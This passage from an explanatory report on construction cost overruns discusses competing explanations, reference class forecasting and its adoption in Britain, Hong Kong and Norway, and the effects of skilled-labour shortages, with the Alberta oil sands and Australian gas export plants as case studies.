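However, preparation can reduce the measured overrun without reducing the final cost, because the owner approves a later and usually higher estimate, as in Sweden. Owners who prepare well may also manage construction better, so comparing companies cannot isolate the effect of preparation. The benefit is clearest when preparation leads an owner to change the design or drop the project.

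### Telling the explanations apart

The five explanations make different predictions about three kinds of case:

| Explanation | Private owner using its own money | Estimate by a neutral outsider | Project with no rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Too low | About right or too high | Too low |
| Strategic misrepresentation | About right, unless managers gain from approval | About right | Less bias |
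| Selection | Too low if proposals compete | Too low for the chosen project | No bias |
| Changes of scope | Too low if the owner adds features | Too low unless the outsider allows for changes | Too low |
| Weak preparation | Too low if the owner commits early | Too low if the outsider relies on the same unfinished design | Too low |

Private projects overrun too, as the chemical plants and Merrow's oil and gas projects show, so lying to taxpayers cannot be the whole explanation. Whether governments do worse is less clear. The study of perceived uniqueness found no difference between public and private projects, but its sample included only six public ones.

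Buehler's observers were too pessimistic, as the planning fallacy predicts, and outside review reduced overruns in Norway. This evidence is suggestive, but a reviewer can correct optimism, expose a lie or reduce random error, which also weakens the effect of selection. We can't tell from the Norwegian result which of these mattered.

The best comparison for projects without rivals is between roads and railways. American states receive most of their federal highway money by formula, so a state's transport department has less need to make any one road look cheap. Railways, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote. In the 2002 sample, roads overran by 20 percent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent and railways by 45 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculated that funding rules might explain the gap. Selection would produce the same gap, and roads are also simpler to build.

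A better test would be for engineers to take a sample of rejected proposals, complete the designs and estimate the costs again. If selection is the main cause, the new estimates should be lower than the old ones on average, because proposals whose costs were overestimated are more likely to be rejected. If planners are optimistic about all proposals, the new estimates should be higher.

### Private firms in a race

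Weak preparation is probably the greatest danger for a company racing to open a factory before its rivals. Every month of design work delays the opening, so the company has a strong reason to start building from unfinished drawings. Its suppliers and neighbours know that it cannot easily cancel, which gives them the same bargaining power as Sweden's municipalities. Some of the extra cost may be worth paying for an earlier opening, but the company still needs to budget for it.

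Scope changes should also remain common, especially if the technology improves during construction and the company wants the latest version. A company that freezes its design for years, as a government sometimes can, may open an outdated plant.

The planning fallacy can affect any project, whoever owns it. A company that has built many similar sites has the records to correct it, but its managers may not use them. In the research on uniqueness, a manager at a global logistics company rated a software installation in the Czech Republic as absolutely unique, explaining that it was the first in that country. The company had already installed the same package at nearly 1,000 other locations. Even a company that consults its records can get its estimate wrong if conditions have changed, for instance if other builders now want the same electricians.

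Strategic misrepresentation probably matters less when a board already wants to build and has the money. It still happens, because division managers compete for capital, contractors for work and young companies for investors. In a race to open first, they may have more reason to understate the time than the cost. A promise to open early can attract customers and discourage rivals, and nobody can disprove it for a year or two.

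Selection among a company's own projects biases estimates less as money becomes plentiful, and not at all if the company builds every site it proposes. Competition between companies can still favour low estimates. When several firms bid for the same land or the same customer, the firm that has most underestimated its costs can offer the best price, and the one with the least realistic schedule can promise the earliest delivery. A customer who always accepts the earliest date should therefore expect it to slip, even if every bidder is honest.

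## Turning past outcomes into a forecast

A forecaster can correct an estimate without knowing why estimates run low. If similar projects cost 30 percent more than their owners expected, and nothing suggests that the next owner estimates any better, adding about 30 percent is a sensible start. Reference class forecasting is a formal procedure for doing this. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in the 1970s to correct for the planning fallacy, and Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi developed it into a tool for government in 2004.

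### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the method and its first official use. A planner takes four steps:

1. Choose a class of completed projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new project.
2. Calculate the overrun of each project in the class and sort the results from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable.
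4. Find the overrun that only this share of past projects exceeded, and add it to the estimate.

The amount added is the uplift. In symbols:

budget = estimate × (1 + Q(p))

Here p is the owner's desired chance of staying within budget, and Q(p) is the smallest overrun that at least a fraction p of past projects did not exceed.

Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads had 172 projects, 128 of them British. Half overran by no more than 15 percent, 80 percent by no more than 32 percent, and 90 percent by no more than 45 percent. A road estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for a 50 percent chance of avoiding an overrun (P50), £132 million for an 80 percent chance (P80) and £145 million for a 90 percent chance (P90). Reducing the risk becomes more expensive per percentage point as the risk falls. Cutting it from 50 to 20 percent adds £17 million to the budget, and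 cutting it from 20 to 10 percent adds another £13 million.

The same calculation gives very different budgets for other projects. The dams in this table are the 245 that Ansar and colleagues studied:

| Class | Projects | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | P80 budget for an estimate of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 132 million |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 155 million |
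| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 157 million |
| Large dams | 245 | 27% | 99% | 199 million |

The typical dam overran by less than the typical railway, but a cautious owner needs a much larger reserve for a dam because so many dams had very large overruns. The reserve also depends on how much risk of an overrun the owner will accept. A P80 budget has an 80 percent chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg's paper gives £504 million as the P80 budget for a metro estimated at £300 million, but that figure matches his P90 uplift of 68 percent. The P80 budget should be £471 million.

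Flyvbjerg recommends P80 or higher for an owner with a single project and no other source of money. For an owner with many projects he recommends P50, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. That works only if the savings are as large as the overruns. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, recommended the mean instead. In the international data they reviewed, the median cost overrun for railways was 19 percent and the mean was 30 percent. A government that built 100 railways estimated at £100 million each would set aside £11.9 billion at P50 and spend about £13 billion.

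### Adoption in Britain and Hong Kong

In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to correct for optimism using data from past projects. The Department for Transport commissioned uplifts from Flyvbjerg and Cowi, who delivered them in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* in June 2004. From August 2004, local authorities had to apply the uplifts when they asked the government for money. The department's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* still requires an adjustment derived from similar projects. Denmark later made the method compulsory for large roads and railways.

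Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2 was the first test case. Its promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the new rail uplifts and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. It warned that these figures were probably still too low, because the uplifts assumed a finished business case and the tram was at an earlier stage. The tram line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, but it combined parts of Line 2 with parts of another planned line, so its cost doesn't directly test the forecast.

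Hong Kong's government commissioned a trial on its own roads in 2012. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, collected records of 25 projects that had each cost more than 100 million Hong Kong dollars. They calculated uplifts for three stages of planning:

| | Broad acceptance | Money earmarked | Ready for tender |
|---|---|---|---|
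| Cost, P50 | 13% | 7% | −1% |
| Cost, P80 | 44% | 34% | 14% |
| Time, P50 | 26% | 22% | 8% |
| Time, P80 | 75% | 53% | 26% |

If planners expect a road to open six years after its broad acceptance, its P80 schedule would therefore be ten and a half years. By the time the government invites tenders, the typical cost estimate is about right, but the typical schedule is still too short.

To check the cost uplifts, the researchers took the 18 projects with usable estimates at the first stage. They left out one at a time, recalculated the uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether the resulting budget would have covered the missing project. The P50 budget did so in nine cases and the P80 budget in 14, or 78 percent. They concluded that the class was robust, but the test could hardly have failed. If you compare each of any 18 different numbers with the median of the other 17, exactly nine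 will fall below it. With the researchers' way of calculating percentiles, the P80 budget could only have covered 13 or 14 projects. A real test needs projects that finished after the planners set the uplift.

### Whether corrected forecasts come true

Good forecasts are both calibrated and accurate. They are calibrated if about 80 percent of projects stay within their P80 budgets, and accurate if final costs are close to the forecasts. Forecasters can easily achieve calibration alone by using very wide ranges, so an evaluation should check both.

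The best-known comparison favours reference class forecasting. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on real projects against two standard techniques. One was Monte Carlo simulation, which runs through a project thousands of times on a computer with randomly varying costs and durations. The other was earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from progress so far. Reference class forecasting had the smallest average errors for both cost and time. According to *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a review of the research, the test covered 56 construction projects and four reference classes of increasing similarity. The most accurate cost forecasts came from the narrowest class, which contained only projects by the same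 company. The review also lists stability as an advantage of the method, but its forecasts are necessarily stable because they aren't revised during the project.

Other tests in the review are mixed:

- Researchers in Turkey calculated uplifts from three quarters of 420 building projects and tried them on the remaining quarter. The uplifts gave the best forecasts before design, but simple regression and a type of neural network did better after it.
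- At Sydney Water, 11 projects that used a related method finished 3.5 percent below their budgets on average, while 30 conventionally estimated projects finished 5.2 percent above. The two groups contained different kinds of project, so the method may not explain the gap.
- In Saudi Arabia, a model that predicted overruns from four groups of causes beat both reference class forecasting and a flat 10 percent contingency.

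The review also counts two studies of offshore wind farms as support, because larger budgets would have made the owners more likely to stay within them. Any budget increase has that effect, so these studies provide little evidence about the quality of the forecasts.

Britain should have the best evidence, since its planners have used official uplifts since 2004. In 2020 Oxford Global Projects recalculated them from much larger samples:

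| | 2004 projects | 2004 uplifts, P50 and P80 | 2020 projects | 2020 uplifts, P50 and P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% and 32% | 977 | 16% and 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% and 57% | 355 | 19% and 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% and 55% | 117 | 20% and 62% |

The P50 uplift for rail fell by half, and the P80 uplift for roads rose by almost half. For British roads alone, the new figures are 18 and 37 percent. These shifts show how much an uplift can change when the reference class grows, but not whether the old uplifts worked. Finding that out would require comparing the corrected budgets with final costs. De Reyck and colleagues asked for such a comparison and for tests on projects outside the sample, but could not run their own because the data were confidential.

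The new uplifts for earlier planning stages need more scrutiny. The P80 uplift is 17 percentage points higher at the outline business case than at the full business case, and 61 points higher at the strategic business case, the first stage. The increases are the same for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and trains, so the consultants seem to have used one common adjustment instead of measuring each type. The median uplift is the same at every stage, which De Reyck and colleagues found hard to reconcile with earlier data on British railways.

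For rail projects, the Department for Transport reported that costs rose by only 7 percent on average beyond estimates that included the existing uplifts and contingencies. In 2012 one of its officials told Flyvbjerg that the uplifts had become too high compared with actual costs. The remark is anecdotal, but it fits the idea that estimators improve once somebody checks their work.

Norway has a better record but uses a different method. Estimators price each part of a project, estimate a range for each price and calculate the odds for the total. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) explains that since 2000 the government has also required consultants with no stake in a large project to make their own estimate. Parliament approves a budget close to P85, but the agency in charge has to manage the project within P50 and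 ask its ministry before spending more.

Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reports results for 94 of these projects. On average they cost 4.4 percent more than the P50 figure. 41 percent came in below that figure, and 74 percent stayed within the budgets set by Parliament. With perfect estimates, 50 percent would have come in below P50 and about 85 percent within budget, so the estimators were still a little optimistic. Part of the budget shortfall arises because Parliament, before setting a budget, subtracts the cost of features that the project could drop in an emergency (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *R-108/25 The State project model*, 2025). These errors are still far smaller than those in most of the records from other countries.

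However, Odeck and colleagues found that overruns on Norwegian roads fell after 2000 because the road authority began to overestimate costs, and that its estimates did not become more accurate. The outside consultants did better. Norway's good record also leaves out cost growth before the final budget, which is set late in planning. *Norwegian state project model* lists this earlier growth as a continuing problem, and in 2017 the government began setting an earlier P50 target to control it.

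### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many classes. A planned £1 billion bridge in Britain could be classed with British bridges, European bridges, transport projects or other billion-pound projects, and each class may imply a different budget. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. No calculation can settle it completely, because a forecaster has to judge which similarities matter.

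In the data behind Britain's 2020 uplifts, the six British bridges and tunnels with records had a P80 overrun of 107 percent, compared with 62 percent for all 117 bridges and tunnels worldwide. An estimate of £1 billion would become £2.07 billion or £1.62 billion, depending on the class used. The consultants found no statistically significant difference between British and foreign projects and recommended the worldwide class. But with only six British cases, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

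A narrow class gives an unreliable percentile because it contains few projects. Oxford Global Projects sets the minimum at 20. Even with 20 randomly chosen projects, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true P80 runs from the 13th-lowest overrun in the sample to the highest. With 172 projects, it runs from about the 74th to the 86th percentile of the sample. A wide class can give a precise P80 that is wrong for the project being forecast. If half the projects in the class are simple and half are difficult, the P80 may suit neither group.

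The forecaster does not have to choose one class and ignore the other. Statisticians often take a weighted average, in which the narrow class counts for more as it grows:

weight on the narrow class = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of projects in the narrow class, and k is the variance of overruns within a class divided by the variance of class averages. In Flyvbjerg's 2004 data, overruns on bridges and tunnels had a standard deviation of 62 points. If national averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, then k is 62² ÷ 15², or about 17, and the six British projects get a weight of 6 ÷ (6 + 17), or 26 percent. Their mean overrun was 60 percent and the worldwide mean was 28 percent, so the combined forecast is about 36 percent.

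The forecast also depends on which similarities define the class. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes two projects alike. Who prepared the estimate may matter as much as the physical type of project. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, found that appraisals of projects financed by international development banks were accurate and showed little optimism, in contrast to earlier findings for national governments. A road that a development bank finances and a national government builds could belong in either group.

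A promoter can abuse this freedom by searching for the class with the lowest overruns. A reviewer can limit this by fixing the class before looking at its results, or by asking for a forecast from each reasonable class. If one class gives £1.6 billion and another £2.1 billion, the owner should know that the choice of class changes the forecast by £500 million.

### Objections to uplifts

Project managers do not always spend their whole reserve. About half of the Hong Kong projects cost less than their first full budgets, contingency included, and Norwegian projects finished 4.8 percent below their approved budgets on average. These results are evidence against builders' claim that reserves get spent because they are there. If that claim is true, an uplift of 32 percent could cause part of the overrun it predicts.

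The outcome probably depends on who controls the money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest giving the contract manager a contingency of 10 percent and the project manager another 10 percent. The department would keep a further 20 percent for whichever project needed it. Norway's rule that agencies must ask before exceeding P50 has the same purpose.

Dishonest promoters are harder to correct for. A promoter who knows that the government will add 32 percent can submit £76 million instead of £100 million, and the corrected figure will again be about £100 million. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method has little potential where low estimates are deliberate, unless independent reviewers check the estimates and promoters are penalised for misleading ones.

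Planners can also count the same risk twice. Suppose a road has a base estimate of £100 million and its engineers have added £20 million for risks. If overruns in the reference class are measured from base estimates, a 32% uplift gives a P80 budget of £132 million, which is £12 million more than the engineers' total. Applying the uplift to the £120 million instead would give about £158 million.

British guidance used to set low uplifts for estimates that already included the average cost of known risks, to avoid counting those risks twice. For a road at the full business case, the official uplift was 3 percent, while the average overrun from base estimates in the 2020 data was 22 percent. The Department for Transport has since told planners to apply uplifts to base costs. De Reyck and colleagues thought either approach could work if planners used it consistently, and noted that an estimate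 including known risks is usually closer to the final cost.

Large uplifts may also distort the choice between projects, as Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries complained in Local Transport Today's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). The complaint has some merit when a well-prepared railway gets the same uplift as a poorly prepared one. But leaving out the uplifts would also distort the choice, by making the riskiest kinds of project look too cheap.

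Old records are another weakness. The rail data in the 2020 update stop in 2011, and some of the bridge and tunnel records date from the 1920s. Age matters less than it would for a price forecast, because the method uses errors in estimates, and dam planners made errors of similar size for seven decades. The forecaster should still drop records from before a major change in practice. The Hong Kong researchers left out estimates from before 1993, when the government introduced a formal risk analysis, although this shrank an already small sample. If conditions have changed for every builder, dropping some of the old records won't fix the forecast, and the planner has to estimate the effect of the change separately.

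Fat tails make high percentiles hard to estimate, but they do less harm to P80. For a Pareto law, the standard error of an estimated percentile, as a fraction of its value, is roughly

(1 ÷ alpha) × √(p ÷ ((1 − p) × n))

With 100 past projects and an alpha of 1.3, the standard error of the estimate is 15 percent of the true value at P80, 34 percent at P95 and 77 percent at P99. A P80 budget can therefore be useful even if nobody can estimate the mean, but 100 records are too few for an owner who wants 99 percent certainty.

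The averages in the 2020 update leave out the worst cases, but that does not solve the problem. De Reyck and colleagues warned that extreme results are part of the risk, and would remove them only if they proved to be mistakes.

### Combining a base rate with facts about the project

A forecast based only on a class of past projects treats a carefully designed project and a careless one the same. But owners nearly always have reasons to think their project is better than average, and accepting those reasons would bring back the optimism the method is supposed to remove. Flyvbjerg's rule is to lower the uplift only if managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the people behind the past projects, and to raise it if there is evidence that they estimate worse.

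Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the forecast. In the 2026 Oxford dataset, 27 percent of rail projects overran by more than half. Suppose a new railway's design is complete when its owner approves the project, and past records show that designs were complete at approval for 20 percent of railways with overruns that large and 50 percent of the others.

- The odds of a large overrun start at 27 to 73, or 0.37.
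- A complete design is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4 times as common among the bad projects, so the odds fall to 0.37 × 0.4, or 0.15.
- Odds of 0.15 correspond to a probability of 13 percent.

If the design were incomplete, the same calculation would give 37 percent. This evidence matters because it separates good projects from bad ones. A detailed list of risks, however much work it took to prepare, should barely change the forecast if nearly every past project had one too.

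Often the evidence is a second forecast, such as an engineer's risk analysis. The forecaster can then combine it with the class by weighting each according to its past accuracy. Suppose the class has a mean overrun of 30 percent with a standard deviation of 40 points. Independent engineers expect an overrun of 10 percent, and their past forecasts were right on average, with errors that had a standard deviation of 20 points. The weights are proportional to 1 ÷ 40² and 1 ÷ 20², so the engineers' forecast counts four times as much:

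(30 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = 14 percent

If the engineers' past errors had been as large as 40 points, the two forecasts would count equally and the combined forecast would be 20 percent. The weight depends on the engineers' record, so their confidence in this project should not affect it. If their forecasts have usually been too low, the forecaster has to correct for that first. The calculation assumes that errors are roughly bell-shaped and that the two forecasts are independent. If the engineers already used the class to make their forecast, combining the two would count it twice.

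Most owners struggle to find a record of the engineers' past errors. Without one, a planner can still compare the two forecasts and investigate any large gap, as Oxford Global Projects recommends. If similar past projects imply a 40 percent reserve and the engineers' list of risks adds up to 10 percent, the list may be incomplete. The project may instead be safer than those in the past, but then someone should be able to explain which common causes of overruns it avoids.

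When the owner first approves a sketch, the class is almost the only evidence to go on. Once builders have finished the foundations and spent a third of the money, their actual costs are better evidence about the rest. Kim and Reinschmidt, whose work the British review describes, proposed a formal method that starts with both the engineers' estimate and the class, then gives more weight to the project's own results as they come in. They reported better predictions than from either starting point alone, but the bridge they tested it on was hypothetical. Another test in the review also favoured a combined forecast but used only eight plans from car manufacturing, so the case for combining rests more on reasoning than on test results.

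## When many projects need the same skilled trades

Forecasts based on past projects can fail in a building boom. If many owners start large projects in the same region at once, they compete for the same electricians, pipefitters and welders. These skilled trades, also called craft labour, take years to learn. With this competition, estimates that would have been right for any one project on its own may all be too low.

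### Why a shortage lowers output

The number of projects in a region can double within a couple of years, which is too little time to double the number of electricians. Deloitte, a consultancy, says it typically takes 18 to 24 months to train a craft worker, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a licensed electrician needs years of apprenticeship. An owner who needs 1,000 electricians next spring therefore has to hire people who are already trained, most of whom already have jobs.

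Higher pay attracts workers from other regions and industries, but only a few at first. Suppose a 10 percent rise in pay brings in 5 percent more electricians within a year. A region that needs 25 percent more would have to raise pay by about 50 percent. If the same 10 percent rise brings in 25 percent more after five years, once young people have had time to train, then 10 percent is enough by that point. Pay can therefore jump early in a boom and fall back later.

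Contractors can also ask their existing workers to work longer hours. *Labor Shortage Impacts on Construction Cost and Schedule* (Vattikuti and colleagues) cites a 15 to 20 percent fall in productivity when people work more than 50 hours a week. If that applies to every hour of a 60-hour week, an electrician gets 20 to 28 percent more done than in a 40-hour week. If the extra hours are paid at time and a half, the employer pays 75 percent more, so each unit of work costs 37 to 46 percent more.

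Workers brought in from elsewhere need flights, housing and allowances. They can also leave for a better offer, and each replacement has to learn the site. *Labour and megaprojects* (Ellem, 2021) reports a union official's account of a two-week induction at Gorgon, an Australian gas project. If every site had a two-week induction, a worker who changed sites every 13 weeks would spend 15 percent of their time in inductions, compared with 4 percent for someone who stayed a year.

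Contractors who can't find experienced people hire beginners, who work slowly and need supervision that takes experienced workers away from their own tasks. Scotty Wristen, who runs a small electrical firm in Abilene, Texas, hires apprentices straight from high school. He told The Texas Tribune to expect four or five months of mistakes that cause delays and cost money. Boyd Worsham, head of the American construction training body NCCER, said in Hansen (2026), *Data centers dominate Georgia construction, creating new labor pressures*, that complete newcomers are also starting their careers on the country's biggest projects and finding them overwhelming.

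### Ten projects and 8,000 electricians

Suppose ten projects start together and each needs 1,000 electricians for 12 months, but only 8,000 electricians are available. The projects need 10 × 1,000 × 12 = 120,000 electrician-months of work, so finishing them all takes at least 120,000 ÷ 8,000 = 15 months.

Each project's finish date depends on how the owners divide the electricians. If each project gets 800, all ten finish at month 15. If eight owners outbid the other two, those eight projects finish on time at month 12, and the last two can only start then. If neither remaining site can use more than 1,000 electricians at once, the last two projects finish at month 24, and 6,000 electricians have no work on these projects in the second year.

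| Division of electricians | First project finishes | Last project finishes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 available, 1,000 each | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| 8,000 available, 800 each | Month 15 | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| 8,000 available, eight owners outbid two | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 14.4 |
| 800 each, with 10 percent lower productivity | Month 16.7 | Month 16.7 | Month 16.7 |

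If the eight highest bidders get all the workers they need, they finish on time, while the other two owners wait twice as long as planned. The average project still finishes slightly sooner than if all ten owners shared the workers equally. Data from only the eight highest bidders would show no delay.

The last row shows the effect of overtime, turnover and inexperience. If they reduce productivity by 10 percent, 8,000 electricians do the work of 7,200, and with equal sharing, no project finishes until nearly month 17. The shortage of people adds three months, and the loss of productivity adds another 1.7.

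Bidding for workers raises labour costs even when it attracts nobody new. At $10,000 a month, 120,000 electrician-months cost $1.2 billion. If the owners raise pay by 20 percent to hire electricians away from one another, the same work by the same 8,000 people costs an extra $240 million.

The effect on a project's total cost depends on how much of its budget goes on labour. If labour is a share s of the budget, pay rises by w and productivity falls by l, then:

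rise in total cost = s × ((1 + w) ÷ (1 − l) − 1)

If labour is 30 percent of the budget, a 20 percent rise in pay and a 10 percent fall in productivity raise the total cost by 10 percent. If labour is 45 percent of the budget, a 50 percent rise in pay and a 20 percent fall in productivity raise the total by 39 percent. A labour shortage can therefore cause a large overrun, but only if labour makes up much of the budget and both pay and productivity worsen sharply. These figures leave out the cost of delay itself, such as interest and idle cranes.

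### Comparisons of projects with and without shortages

In *Impact of Skilled Labor Availability on Construction Project Cost Performance*, Karimi, Taylor and colleagues (2018) used two industry databases to compare 97 projects in the United States and Canada. Projects that ran short of craft workers had significantly larger cost overruns than those that did not. Vattikuti and colleagues give the study's highest figure as 19 percent.

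*Analysis of the impact of craft labour availability on North American construction*, an earlier paper by Karimi, Taylor and Goodrum (2017), also used 97 projects, which finished between 2001 and 2014. Projects with shortages of craft workers had lower productivity and larger schedule overruns. In both databases, results were worse where recruiting had been harder.

The research was part of a programme at the Construction Industry Institute, an American research body that works with owners and contractors. The Construction Industry Institute's *Is There a Demographic Craft Labor Cliff that Will Affect Project Performance?* (2015) grades shortages on a five-level scale:

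| Level | Effect of staffing difficulties |
|---|---|
| None | No delay to construction |
| Slight | The project used up float or contingency |
| Moderate | Individual activities finished late |
| Severe | The project missed milestones |
| Very severe | The whole project was late |

The scale is useful to managers because it includes shortages that use up slack before anyone outside the project notices. It is less useful for measuring how shortages affect schedules, because a shortage counts as very severe only if it made the project late. If the 2017 paper measured recruiting difficulty in a similar way, the link it found between recruiting difficulty and delay is partly true by definition.

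The link with cost avoids that circularity, but Karimi's cost model used each project's actual cost as its other predictor, and actual cost already includes any overrun. It is also unclear whether shortages cause the overruns, since workers may leave a badly run site, and large projects both need more people and tend to overrun more. Shortages very likely have some effect, but these comparisons probably don't isolate its size.

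Shortages also differ between trades. *Assessing the Criticality of Construction Trades* (Elbashbishy and El-Adaway, 2026) reports 106 industry experts' assessments of ten trades. Electrical work and plumbing had the worst shortages, and finishing trades were less affected. Shortages in concreting and ironworking were only moderate but had large effects on cost and schedule, presumably because nobody can wire or plumb a building before its frame is up. The schedule was at greater risk than the budget for most trades, but not for electrical work or plumbing. These are experts' opinions, so they are better evidence of which trades worry the industry than of how many months a shortage adds.

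### Alberta's oil sands

In the 2000s, oil companies built mines and processing plants in northern Alberta, Canada, to extract heavy oil from sand. *Alberta*, in Petroleum News, listed overruns of 63 percent on Shell's Athabasca project, 70 percent on Suncor's Millennium, 79 percent on Long Lake and 105 percent on an expansion by Syncrude. Their average of 79 percent is far above the 31 percent for oil and gas projects in the 2026 Oxford dataset. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the magazine listed projects that had gone badly and its figures probably include inflation. But *Why Cost and Schedule Overruns on Mega Oil Sands Projects?* (Jergeas and Ruwanpura, 2009) also reported that every recent large oil sands project had overrun significantly.

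Labour was part of the problem from early on. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that several projects were competing for workers around the remote town of Fort McMurray, whose population grew by 16 percent in one year. By November 2001 the estimate for the Athabasca project had risen 36 percent. Shell said workers had been difficult to find and productivity was "well below the levels assumed in original estimates".

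It is less clear whether Alberta as a whole had a shortage then. Marchand and Song (2013), in *An Examination of Alberta Labour Markets*, applied a provincial government rule that unemployment below 4.5 percent indicates a shortage. The rate first fell below that level in 2005, reached 3.4 percent in 2006 and rose with the 2008 recession. By this measure, the shortage came only near the end of a boom that began in the mid-1990s, and about four years after Shell's complaint. But the general unemployment rate is a crude measure, because it also counts unemployed people, such as shop assistants, who can't do a pipefitter's job.

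Several other things raised costs at the same time. ENR's *Oil Sands Boom Extracts Toll on Costs* attributed the increases to expensive materials as well as labour. At Horizon, another oil sands project, the owner warned that a $6.8 billion expansion could cost up to $1.9 billion more, or 28 percent. ENR's *Alberta's Booming Oil Sands Boast Cold Weather, Hot Market* attributed much of this possible increase to cold weather, which had slowed the crews. Cold lowers productivity, as inexperience does, but hiring more electricians would not have prevented the time lost to it.

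Edward Merrow, whose firm compares industrial projects, told Alberta's project owners in *Attack the Real Issues* (2015) that the performance of crews on site was "rarely a root cause of project problems". He directed them instead to unclear business objectives, the quality of their teams and whether they followed good working methods. His firm sells advice on these subjects, so he stands to gain from this diagnosis. The diagnosis is also compatible with a labour shortage, because an owner who starts construction with unfinished drawings wastes hours of scarce labour.

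Workers did respond to the boom. Alberta gained 62,000 people through net migration in 2006, while Ontario lost 34,000, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. Marchand and Song found that employment shifted towards the occupations with the largest pay rises. Even so, an analyst quoted by Hart Energy estimated that the province would need 16,000 more construction workers within two years. Newcomers could only partly relieve the shortage because they also needed houses, schools and roads, which took more builders.

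### Australia's gas export plants

Between 2007 and 2012, energy companies committed themselves to eight plants that cool Australian natural gas into a liquid for export by ship. ACCR, an Australian shareholder group critical of new gas projects, compared their results with the forecasts made at the final investment decision. Together they were supposed to cost US$173 billion and actually cost US$234 billion, an overrun of 35 percent. All eight cost more than forecast and started late, and the reported reasons for the extra cost vary widely:

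| Project | Planned start | Actual start | Reported reasons for extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto | 2010 | 2012 | Replacement of a gas flare and insulation |
| Gorgon | 2014 | 2017 | Labour costs, low productivity, logistics, weather, exchange rate |
| Queensland Curtis | 2014 | 2015 | Exchange rate, local prices, regulation, changes of scope |
| Gladstone | 2015 | 2016 | Earlier spending on gas fields |
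| Australia Pacific | 2015–16 | 2016 | Revised well plans, water rules, costs at other projects, larger contingency |
| Wheatstone | 2016 | 2017 | Late modules, underestimated materials |
| Ichthys | End of 2016 | 2018 | Late vessels, unsafe electrical work, changes of scope |
| Prelude | 2017 | 2019 | New floating technology |

Labour is listed explicitly only for Gorgon, though "local prices" at Queensland Curtis may include wages. The list is incomplete because owners choose what to tell investors, but it doesn't suggest that one shortage caused all eight overruns.

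The three Queensland projects (Queensland Curtis, Gladstone and Australia Pacific) offer the closest thing to a test of whether competition for resources was the industry's main problem. Their owners built them in the same region, at the same time and with the same main contractor, Bechtel, so they were competing for its resources. If such competition had been the main problem, these three should have done worst. But each started no more than about a year late, while Gorgon was three years late and Pluto and Prelude were each two years late. Gladstone's overrun, excluding spending on older gas fields, was 16 percent, less than half the average for the eight projects. Competition may still have raised costs in Queensland, but projects elsewhere evidently had worse difficulties.

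A change in the exchange rate can cause an overrun even if work doesn't slow down. Suppose an owner budgets in US dollars but will spend 60 percent of the money in Australia. If the Australian dollar rises by 20 percent, the project costs 12 percent more in US dollars. Chevron, the American company that led the Gorgon project, said exchange rates caused part of the overrun there.

Gorgon is also the clearest example of people blaming workers for cost increases that had other causes. Between 2009 and 2014 its expected cost rose from US$37 billion to US$54 billion, or 46 percent. Executives and newspapers complained about pay, and some reports put cooks' pay at up to A$350,000 a year. Ellem examined more than 40 payslips and tax returns and found no cook paid that much. A chief cook's agreed pay was about A$129,000 when the project started and had reached A$162,000 under some agreements by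 2013. A study commissioned by the maritime union put the wages of ships' crews at less than 1 percent of the project's cost.

That last figure rules out ships' crews as the cause, but not the much larger workforce of electricians, welders and pipefitters. Labour makes up slightly less than half the cost of a conventional gas export plant, according to *Extending the LNG boom* (Ellis, Heyning and Legrand, 2013), a study for the consultancy McKinsey. If labour was 45 percent of Gorgon's budget, its cost would have had to roughly double to add $17 billion. Pay typically rose by about a third, which would double labour costs only if productivity also fell by about a third.

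Productivity did fall, but one reason, Chevron's Australian head told a parliamentary inquiry in 2013, was that the company had brought workers to the site, on Barrow Island, before it could supply them with materials. The island is a nature reserve about 100 kilometres offshore, so cargo had to arrive by sea and pass quarantine. In one case dock workers had to unload and rewash hundreds of containers because birds had fouled them. Ellem heard much of this from workers and union officials, who had their own reasons to blame managers, but dock supervisors logged the same sorts of delay.

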